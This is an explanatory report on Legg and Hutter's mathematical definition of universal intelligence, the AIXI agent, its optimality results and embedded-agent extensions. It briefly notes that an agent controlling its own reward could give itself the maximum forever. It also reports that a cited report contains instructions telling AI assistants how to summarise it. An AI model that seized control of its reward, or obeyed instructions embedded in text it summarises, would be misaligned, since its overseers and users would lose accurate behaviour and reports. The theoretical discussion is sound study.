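# The Legg–Hutter definition of universal intelligence and the expectations it set for general AI

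## What were Legg and Hutter trying to define?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence for systems of any kind, from people and animals to robots and computer programs. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the full version in December 2007, while Legg was finishing a doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. They define a system's intelligence by how much reward it would be expected to collect across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. Reward is a number that measures how good the system's situation is.

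The definition came out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-maximising agent that no computer could ever run. Both the definition and AIXI have had wider influence than most theory of this kind. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and writers on the dangers of AI adopted AIXI as a stock example of a superintelligent machine.

### The trouble with existing tests

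In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began from the complaint that "nobody really knows what intelligence is". This is less of a problem for people than for machines, since the standard psychological tests for people agree with one another fairly well and predict school results. Legg and Hutter wanted a single concept that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots, chat-bots and even bare prediction algorithms, which have almost nothing in common in their bodies, senses or surroundings.

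IQ tests do not extend to machines, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Early testers divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers fit the scores to a bell curve centred on 100. Neither method suits machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and their average changes whenever the technology improves. The content of the tests also becomes outdated. Memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence, but computers do both easily.

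Research on animals came closer to what Legg and Hutter needed. An experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat, so she rewards the right behaviour with food and lets the rat work out the task. Animal researchers also know that tests designed by humans can easily mislead, since rats learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through their other senses. Legg and Hutter adopted the method of reward, which has a known drawback. A poor result may mean that the animal could not solve the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

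Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on particular senses, environments, goals or hardware, and that rested on principles unlikely to change. Ideally, it would also be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. They postponed the practical test and said they were offering only a definition, because nobody can compute the score exactly.

### From ten definitions to one sentence

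Legg and Hutter listed ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and drew from them three features that their formal definition should capture.

All ten definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with a problem, situation or environment outside itself. They also tie intelligence to success. Walter Dearborn wrote of a capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain, which may be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another. Success implies a goal, though the definitions leave open what the goal is. Finally, they put heavy stress on learning, adaptation and new situations. An individual that has to adapt cannot have known its environment fully in advance, so intelligence must be an ability to cope with a range of possibilities that nobody could fully foresee.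 Legg and Hutter combined these three features in their informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

Legg and Hutter deliberately left reasoning, planning, memory and creativity out of their definition. A well-known statement signed by 52 experts defines intelligence by listing such abilities. Legg and Hutter replied that intelligence is the effect of having them, and that a different set of abilities, including ones that humans lack, might produce the same effect. They were more critical of Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", which still leaves "abstract" to be defined, and of definitions based on how much an agent knows, which would seem to make a library intelligent.

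Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" is a harder case because it raises the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but knows little, and an adult will do better at most tasks today. The answer in the 2007 paper depends on time. Handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, while handling it eventually may only require trying a vast number of solutions. Intelligence is then the ability to adapt as fast as the problem allows. This makes learning more important than stored knowledge, though an agent that already knows a great deal about its environment will still do better there, and under the informal definition that counts toward its intelligence.

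The psychologists give the definition less support than its derivation suggests. Legg and Hutter chose those ten because, in their view, the ten take a similar perspective, so the agreement among them is partly a result of the selection. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a wider survey from the same year, lists about 70 definitions, and several fit poorly with Legg and Hutter's own. Howard Gardner's, for example, requires that the problems solved or products made have value in some culture, a local standard that a universal definition has to leave out.

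Legg and Hutter's informal definition is much closer to those of AI researchers. In the same collection, David Fogel, writing in 1995, calls intelligent any system that adapts its behaviour "to meet goals in a range of environments". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, speaks of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and Ben Goertzel of complex goals in complex environments. The informal definition was thus already common in AI by 2007, and the mathematics behind it was new. But Ray Kurzweil, Pei Wang, David Poole, and Allen Newell with Herbert Simon also mention limits on time, computation or other resources, and for them an intelligent system does well within those limits. Legg and Hutter's informal definition and the formula built on it both leave these limits out.

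### The mathematics came first

*Universal Intelligence* starts with the psychologists, then gives an informal definition, then a formula. The ideas developed largely in the reverse order. Hutter had already described AIXI and a way of ranking agents that puts AIXI at the top. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) explained the next step: if AIXI really is optimally intelligent, one can turn the problem around and use the theory behind it to define intelligence. He added that the specific formulation of the measure was his own. The survey of experts therefore served as a check on a mathematical idea that Legg and Hutter already had, and not as an independent way of arriving at the definition, though this doesn't make the definition wrong.

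The main dates are these:

- 2000: Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduces AIXI (then written AIξ) and argues that one can formulate most or all facets of intelligence as the pursuit of a goal. Legg dates the underlying work to the late 1990s.
- 2005: Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, give a two-page summary of the measure at an international AI conference.
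- 2007: the full paper appears in December, six months after the collection of definitions.
- 2008: the university accepts Legg's thesis in June. AIXI, he notes there, is still not widely known among academics, though it has caught the imagination of people interested in general-purpose AI.
- 2010: Legg founds DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google later buys it.

### Agents, environments and rewards

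Legg and Hutter start the formal work with three words from their informal definition: agent, goal and environment. They explain these with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, a player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The game then repeats with new coins.

The player is the agent. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Here the player observes how the coins land, receives a reward of one dollar or nothing, and chooses one of three possible guesses. The environment is everything the player interacts with, meaning the coins, the tossing and the payout. Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given all that has happened so far.

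A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from its history. "Always guess one head" is a good policy when the coins are fair, since one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A better policy is to count the results and switch guesses if the coins turn out to be biased. In the mathematics, the agent is its policy, so its internal workings make no difference. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

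Legg and Hutter used a reward signal as a compromise between building a goal into the agent and explaining the goal in words. Building it in would restrict each agent to a single goal. Explaining it would require an agent that understands language, which in 2007 seemed far too much to assume of machines in general. With a reward signal, the agent's goal is, in a narrow sense, always to get as much reward as possible, but the environment decides what earns reward, which can be winning a game or solving a puzzle. This approach assumes, as Hutter already had in 2000, that anything one might reasonably call a goal can be expressed as a sum of numbers.

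Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that follows the same pattern. A system acts, receives rewards, and changes so that it earns more. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit each time it sits on command will come to sit more often.

### Simplicity and prediction

Legg and Hutter limited "a wide range of environments" to the computable ones. Something is computable if a program could work it out, given enough time and memory. An environment can still involve chance, because only its probabilities have to be computable. For example, no program can predict the particular run of heads and tails that a person will get by tossing a fair coin this afternoon, but a very short one can give the probability of each possible run. The limit still leaves infinitely many environments, and they can be arbitrarily complicated.

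Weighting simple environments more heavily requires a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a few lines of code will print it, while a long string of random digits has a high K because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Marcus Hutter compared K to the size of the smallest possible self-extracting zip file. K depends somewhat on the computer the program is written for, called the reference machine, but changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. There is no general way to calculate K, because one can never rule out a shorter program that takes longer to finish.

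Legg's thesis gives the clearest example of how this applies to prediction. A parent comes home to find a chair against the refrigerator and fewer cookies in the jar. The daughter may have climbed up, or a short, hungry burglar may have picked the lock. Both explanations fit the evidence, so the parent should discard neither, but the simpler one deserves more belief. If the television is also missing, the burglar becomes more plausible. The universal prior makes this preference for simplicity numerical by giving every computable hypothesis a starting weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with roughly a thousandth of its weight.

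Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, predicts by starting from the universal prior and updating it on the data. In an example from the thesis, a coin is equally likely, before any tosses, to be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, and it then lands heads four times in a row. A double-headed coin always does this, a fair coin does it one time in sixteen, and a double-tailed coin never does. The probability that the coin is double-headed is now 16/17, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 33/34. Solomonoff's method updates in the same way, but it considers every computable hypothesis and starts from the universal prior instead of equal odds.

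Solomonoff proved a strong bound on this method's error. If the squared difference between its predictions and those of someone who knows the true process is added up over an infinite sequence, the expected total is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true process in bits. For a process of 100 bits, that is under 35. Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because the universal prior depends on K. The method also only makes predictions, so it can forecast the motion of the planets but can't play chess. Hutter added the choice of actions to get AIXI, which his retrospective *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

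### Language models and AGI

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A phone keyboard does this in a small way when it suggests "you" after "thank". Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. A model trained on thousands of recipes, for example, learns that "oven" tends to follow "preheat the", and also learns a good deal about cooking. The model takes no actions during pretraining, and nobody rewards it for reaching a goal. Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards.

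In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Like a new office assistant, it could read a contract, plan a trip and pick up an unfamiliar spreadsheet without special preparation for any of them. Legg similarly described AGI on the Dwarkesh Podcast as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, possibly more. By the end of 2025 he had split the idea into stages, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do what most people can, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

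Both stages use humans as the standard, which the 2007 definition was designed to avoid. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score lower on their scale than some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human eyes and ears. A machine might therefore meet Legg's later standard for AGI while its universal intelligence score remained unknown. Nor would a high score by itself guarantee that a machine could write a decent business letter on its first day.

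## How does the formula turn that idea into a number?

An informal reading of the formula, from *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), is that one adds up how well an agent does in each computable environment and lets the simpler ones count for more. In symbols, the universal intelligence score of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments included in the measure. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's total reward in that environment, averaged over any chance events. The weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, follows the same rule as the universal prior and halves with every extra bit of complexity. The sign $\Sigma$ means adding up the weighted rewards for every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

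The score always lies between 0 and 1, because an agent can earn at most 1 in any environment and the weights add up to at most 1. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, Legg and Hutter (2006) also write the sum as performance in one large environment that mixes all the others according to their weights. The score is then the agent's expected reward when it is placed in an environment drawn at random, with simple ones more likely to come up, and isn't told which one it is in. If the weights add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that no environment is drawn and the agent earns nothing.

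### Reward in place of instructions

$V$ is a sum of rewards, so the formula depends on the decision to convey the agent's goal through rewards rather than words. People can easily tell each other what to do, but Legg and Hutter called a sufficient command of language "too strong an assumption" to make about agents in general. They noted that direct explanation does not work very well even with a dog or a cat.

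This was a claim about agents in general, not a prediction of how machines would develop. The argument is sound for a scale that has to include flies, since a fly can't be given instructions. But it has the same drawback as reward-based tests on animals, because the score mixes skill at a task with skill at finding out what the task is. A person who knows the rules of the coin game can guess "one head" from the first toss, while an agent that starts without the rules may waste several tosses on the other guesses.

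Observations and actions can still include language. A conversation or a written exam counts as an environment, and an agent that understands English would earn more reward in it. But a program that simulates an English speaker is long, so each such environment has a tiny weight and adds almost nothing to the score.

The assumption no longer looks strong for the leading AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, addresses AI assistants in ordinary English and tells them how to summarise it, including which lists they should not shorten.

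Legg and Hutter placed the source of reward outside the agent, even though reward in people seems to come from inside, as with the pain of touching something hot. An agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. Legg and Hutter compared this to people taking drugs. They thought the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they made this system part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

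### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter wanted $E$ to be as large as possible, because they saw flexibility as one of the main differences between people and the AI of the time. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

The largest conceivable set would contain every rule that assigns probabilities to observations and rewards, computable or not. Legg and Hutter rejected it because some of these rules have no finite description, so nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them. Most would also be infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore kept only the computable rules.

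One objection is that the real world may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answered that a computer could in principle work out the probabilities given by every law of standard physics. Quantum theory and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but they are still computable. If physicists discovered an incomputable process, one could try to rebuild the definition on a new model of computation. Their best reply is that, whatever physicists discover, computable theories already describe the world very accurately over a huge range of situations, so an agent that copes with computable environments should cope with most of the real world.

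### A cap on total reward

Adding up rewards over an unlimited future can make agents hard to compare. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, where a cycle is one exchange of observation, reward and action. A second agent explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then finds a way to earn 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at about cycle 640 and then stays ahead. Which agent is better depends on how much one values early reward over late reward. If both run forever, both totals are infinite.

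Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which shrinks a reward by a fixed proportion for every cycle of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away. Discounting makes the totals finite, but it gives the agent little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter found any fixed horizon unacceptable in a universal measure, because there is always some task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. The discount factor would also be a free parameter, so each value would give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted a single one.

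Legg and Hutter saw some appeal in a discount that falls with the square of the cycle number. An agent would then look ahead about as far as it has already lived, much as people rarely plan for more years ahead than their own age. But they chose the simpler approach of dropping discounting and including in $E$ only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines when its rewards arrive, so $E$ includes some that favour haste by giving rewards early and others that favour patience by giving them late.

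The cap rules out the original coin game, because a player who keeps guessing will eventually collect more than one dollar. The game would qualify if the prize started at 50 cents and halved after every toss.

An agent's total reward in any environment is capped at 1, but in some environments even the best possible agent earns no more than, say, 1/4. The formula does not scale these results up to 1, so these environments affect the score less than their weights alone would suggest.

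Later work has also left discounting to the environments but has sometimes changed the range of total reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), for example, lets expected totals run from −1 to 1, so an agent's total can be negative. This requires an extra condition to ensure that the total converges. Without it, an environment could alternate rewards of −1 and 1 forever, so the running total would never settle and no agent would have a value there.

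### Complexity, not difficulty

The environments in $E$ cannot all have equal weights, because there are infinitely many of them and even tiny equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

IQ tests rely on this principle. If a question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. The four given numbers are consistent with both answers, but people answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and examiners mark them right.

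Legg and Hutter went further and argued that using the razor well can matter more than succeeding. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets each note only by answering yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player will be saying yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not bright enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but nobody would call that answer intelligent. An intelligent player chooses the action most likely to succeed, given what they know. The measure should therefore reward using the razor on average, even if doing so sometimes leads to disaster, and it does this by giving simple environments more weight.

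The formula weights environments by complexity, although difficulty may seem a more natural choice because people often think of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter called a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and they showed with an example that a complex environment can be easy. Imagine an environment with intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent will probably fail to predict what it sees next, but doing nothing is an optimal policy. The weights have to follow complexity because an agent that uses Occam's razor will expect simple worlds, and the razor applies to explanations of how the world works, not to how hard it is to get what one wants there.

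This reasoning shows that the weights suit an agent that prefers simple explanations, but not that the preference is correct. If simple environments dominate the test, an agent that expects them will do well, whatever the real world is like. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) lists the lack of an actual measure of difficulty as a recurring problem in turning the formula into a test.

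*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for favouring agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because whenever infinitely many weights have a finite sum, a finite number of them must make up nearly all of it. The criticism is therefore better aimed at Legg and Hutter's choice of which environments to favour, and how strongly.

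### Two small games and chess

Legg and Hutter described two tiny environments in enough detail for a reader to work out $V$ by hand.

In the alternation game, the agent chooses up or down and observes only its reward. It earns a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ only if its last two choices differ. The environment moves first in each cycle, so the first possible reward comes in cycle 3 and depends on the agent's choices in cycles 1 and 2. An agent that alternates perfectly earns a total of $1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + \cdots = 1/4$.

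In the slide game, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide and can rest or climb. Resting in cycle $k$ pays $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing pays nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides back down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle $k$ pays $2^{-k}$. If the agent's first move counts as cycle 1, an agent that always rests earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 and so on, or 1/16 in total. An agent that always climbs earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3, which is more than five times as much. (Legg and Hutter gave a formal timing rule only for the alternation game. Applying the same delay to the slide would halve both of its totals and leave their order unchanged.)

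Combining these results requires the complexity of each game, which nobody can calculate. For illustration, suppose that the alternation game has a complexity of 4 bits, the slide game 6 bits and chess 20 bits. The true values would be different and would depend on the reference machine, and a real score would also include infinitely many other environments. Suppose too that perfect chess earns a total reward of 1.

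One agent, the generalist, plays both small games perfectly and earns nothing at chess. Another, the specialist, plays perfect chess but always rests at the bottom of the slide and never alternates.

| Environment | Invented complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Slide | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 1 |
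| **Weighted total** | | | **1/48, about 0.021** | **about 0.00098** |

The generalist scores about 21 times as much as the specialist. Only about a thousandth of the specialist's score comes from chess, and the rest comes from sitting at the bottom of the slide. If the other numbers stay the same, the specialist would outscore the generalist only if chess had a complexity of 5 bits or less, which would make it simpler than the slide game.

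The generalist's 1/4 in the alternation game assumes that it alternates from its first move. Half of that reward arrives in cycle 3. An agent that has to learn the pattern, and earns every reward only from cycle 11 onwards, gets about 0.001 from those cycles. In games with this reward schedule, happening to start with the right habit can earn an agent far more than the ability to learn. Halving the reward each cycle keeps the total under the cap, but rewards that shrink more slowly can do so too. If the reward in cycle $k$ were $1/(k(k+1))$, the total over all cycles would be exactly 1, and an eleventh of it would still be available after ten cycles.

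### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter ranked several agents by reasoning about the formula, without calculating any scores. From lowest to highest, their order is:

1. An agent that acts at random. It cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.
2. Deep Blue. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.
3. A table learner. It records which rewards followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.
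4. A two-step learner. Its table covers the last two observations, actions and rewards, so it can learn to alternate.
5. A planner. It also estimates the next two rewards and tries to maximise their sum, so it can learn that climbing the slide is worth a cycle without pay.

At the top of the scale is AIXI, which has the highest possible score.

Deep Blue's place in this order depends on what it does when it is not playing chess, which Legg and Hutter did not specify. They ranked the random agent lowest among agents that are not trying to do badly, and so below Deep Blue. With the invented numbers, however, the random agent scores higher than the chess specialist. It averages 1/8 in the alternation game and 0.225 in the slide game, where it often climbs by accident. Even with nothing from chess, its score is about 0.011, more than eleven times the specialist's. If the specialist moved at random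 outside chess, it would score slightly higher than the random agent.

The argument about the table learner has a similar gap. Legg and Hutter argued that it beats the random agent in almost all environments and so has a higher score. But the score depends on how much weight each environment has, and almost all environments have very little. The conclusion follows only if the table learner also wins in the simple environments, which have most of the weight. It probably does, since Legg and Hutter pointed out that many very simple environments also have structure it can use, but they did not prove it. The two-step learner can learn everything the table learner can, but it has a larger table to fill and may learn more slowly, which lowers its score where the early rewards are the largest.

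The formula also ranks some agents oddly. An agent that can only learn to predict an endless run of 0s or of 1s would outrank a machine that can only play chess, because the programs that generate those sequences are so short. People who play chess can also continue a row of zeros, so this odd ranking occurs only with very narrow machines.

Legg and Hutter did not place humans in this ranking. They expected a person to recognise and exploit the pattern in an extremely simple environment, but thought it hard to know without experiments how well a person would do in more complex ones. Many things people do unusually well, such as following a conversation or recognising a face, belong to environments that take long programs to describe, and the formula gives each such environment very little weight.

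### How the agent works inside

The definition treats an agent as just its policy, so it "places no limits" on the agent's internal workings, as Legg and Hutter put it. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever produces their actions.

The philosopher Ned Block had already raised a difficulty for any test based on behaviour. He described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass for a person, but it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter accepted that a lookup table would score highly if it really did well across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it did so. They likewise held that understanding and consciousness count only if they measurably affect performance.

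Legg and Hutter left out limits on computation and other resources because they considered such limits either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. They still considered efficiency an important aim for AI research. The score does favour agents that learn from little data, because slow learners miss rewards.

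Legg and Hutter described the agent's goal as getting as much reward as possible, but their formula measures only how much reward the agent gets, not its motives. In the alternation game, a timer that flips a switch up and down would earn the full 1/4, even though it has no goal and would keep flipping if the rewards stopped. A high score across many environments does require an agent that adapts, because each environment calls for different behaviour. But the score doesn't show whether such an agent wants reward, something that usually comes with reward, or nothing at all.

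## What is AIXI, and why does it score highest?

By definition, AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, so we know its motive, which we could not infer from an agent's score alone. It uses Solomonoff induction to make predictions and decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to act on them.

### The equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's action in cycle $t$ as

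$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{x_{t+m}}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}]\sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m})$$

Here $a$ is an action, and $x$ is the observation and reward $r$ that the agent receives in return. The agent looks $m$ cycles ahead. The set of environments, $\mathcal{M}$, contains all the computable ones and some whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. The last term, $\mu(x_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m})$, is the probability that environment $\mu$ would produce the observations and rewards $x_{1:t+m}$ if the agent took the actions $a_{1:t+m}$.

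The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The final sum goes through every environment and multiplies its simplicity weight by the probability it gives to a complete history, past and future. An environment that made the actual past unlikely therefore contributes little, whatever it predicts next, and one that ruled the past out contributes nothing. AIXI needs no learning step beyond this weighting. The square brackets contain the total reward in the imagined future. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs then work back from the last cycle to the present, averaging over the environment's possible responses and picking the best action at each cycle.

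AIXI considers all computable environments, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits experience, and searches every possible course of action for the one with the highest expected reward. It plans much as a chess player does when she considers each move, each possible reply and her best answer to it, but it also has to infer the rules of the game.

### One decision

Suppose only two environments were possible, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other. Action B gives a reward of 0.3 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other.

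| | Weight of simpler environment | Weight of other environment | Expected reward from A | Expected reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | **0.40** | **0.44** |
| After one observation | 0.97 | 0.03 | **0.49** | **0.32** |

At the start AIXI chooses B, even though A is the better action in the environment that is four times as likely. AIXI weights the reward from each action by the probability of each environment, and B yields slightly less reward than A in the likely environment but much more in the unlikely one.

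AIXI then makes an observation that had a probability of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other. Multiplying the old weights by these probabilities gives 0.72 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.97 and 0.03, which make A the better action.

AIXI explores because information can raise its expected reward. In the same example, if it could make the observation before choosing, it would take A after this result, which has a probability of 0.74, and B after any other. Its expected reward would rise from 0.44 to about 0.56, so it would give up as much as 0.12 to observe first. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore needs no bonus for curiosity. It explores when it expects the information to add more reward than exploring gives up, and stops once it is certain enough.

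### First place by construction

AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward across all environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. The universal intelligence score is that same expected reward, so AIXI scores highest by definition. Because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from Hutter's ranking of agents, AIXI's rank is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the score measures intelligence. Any reason to doubt the weights in AIXI's definition is also a reason to doubt them in the score.

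AIXI's objective matches the intelligence score only if both use the same reference machine, set of environments and way of handling time. The equation above covers a fixed number of future cycles, and other versions of AIXI discount later rewards. Legg and Hutter rejected both methods for their measure, so the highest-scoring agent is a version of AIXI that counts all future reward in environments where total reward is capped.

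AIXI has the highest weighted average, but other agents can still outscore it in particular environments. The timer that flips a switch up and down earns the full 1/4 in the alternation game from its first move, while AIXI may lose some of that reward before it finds the pattern.

### Which optimality results survived

Hutter and his colleagues once claimed much more for AIXI than the highest average score. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter suggested that one could regard it as the first complete theory of AI, because it reduces most AI problems to purely computational questions. Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI would rapidly learn an accurate model of its environment and then act optimally. But Hutter later helped to take back several of these claims. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Leike concluded that "no nontrivial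 and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that, across all computable environments, every agent has this property, including one that never does anything. If two agents differ, there is some history after which they act differently. One can write a program for an environment that leads up to that point and then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second agent none. The second agent therefore can't do at least as well as the first in every environment.

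*Goedel Machines*, a paper on self-improving programs, summarises another result, that over a long life AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided that a single agent can achieve this in every environment of the set. The condition holds for some restricted sets in which no mistake is permanent. It fails for the set of all computable environments, where some mistakes are permanent. For example, in one environment pressing the left button first leads to reward forever and pressing the right one first leads to no reward ever, in another the buttons are reversed, and no agent can know in advance which of the two it is in.

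Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that in some computable environments AIXI never learns to act as well as possible, even judged only from the situation it has ended up in. Leike and Hutter traced the failure to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, and if AIXI expects disaster from pulling a lever, it will never pull it to check. With a badly chosen prior, this can keep AIXI repeating almost any behavior that earns a modest reward.

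Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration and does reach the best available performance on average over time, but it has to try actions it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter also doubted that this kind of optimality is worth having, because an agent can achieve it by falling into a trap where all its actions are optimal because none of them can make any difference.

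Claims about AIXI's predictions have held up better. A bound like Solomonoff's limits the predictions' total expected squared error in any computable environment to 0.69 times the environment's complexity in bits. AIXI therefore learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, though it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

### No computer can run it

The equation depends on $K$, which no general method can calculate, and it sums over infinitely many environments. A program can get closer to the right answer the longer it runs, but it can't in general determine how close it is.

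Planning would take a great deal of computation even if someone supplied the predictions. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts in each cycle, looking 8 cycles ahead means comparing about 280 trillion possible futures. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXI(t,l), which limits running time and program length. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI improve with more computation, but that the amount needed for each further step in intelligence grows very rapidly.

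AIXI's uncomputability also limits what it can model. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate or approximate from below, and AIXI itself can't be simulated or approximated that way. None of the hypotheses in its mixture therefore describes a world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI. If two AIXIs played cards, neither would have the correct explanation of the other's play among its hypotheses.

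The equation separates the agent from the world in a second way. AIXI predicts what it will see but not what it will do, because its actions enter the formula as free choices. It can learn that reward stops after a certain action, but it can't represent this as damage to the machine that does its reasoning, because it doesn't model itself as a machine in the world. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) lists this separation among the standing criticisms of AIXI, and it matters for what such an agent would do with control over its own reward.

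### Putting the agent back into the world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, try to repair both faults. They replace environments with "universes", which are rules that give the probability of everything that happens, including the agent's own actions. The agent starts by giving simpler universes higher probability, as AIXI does with environments, and updates on its own actions as well as its observations.

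This changes how the agent should think about others like itself. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round in which each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A standard agent treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. Cooperating then has the higher expected reward if the probability that the copy makes the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71%.

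Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity already favours this sort of reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the shared part of their programs needs writing only once. Whether the reasoning is rational is disputed. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, holds that an agent should count only what its choice causes, and that cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate.

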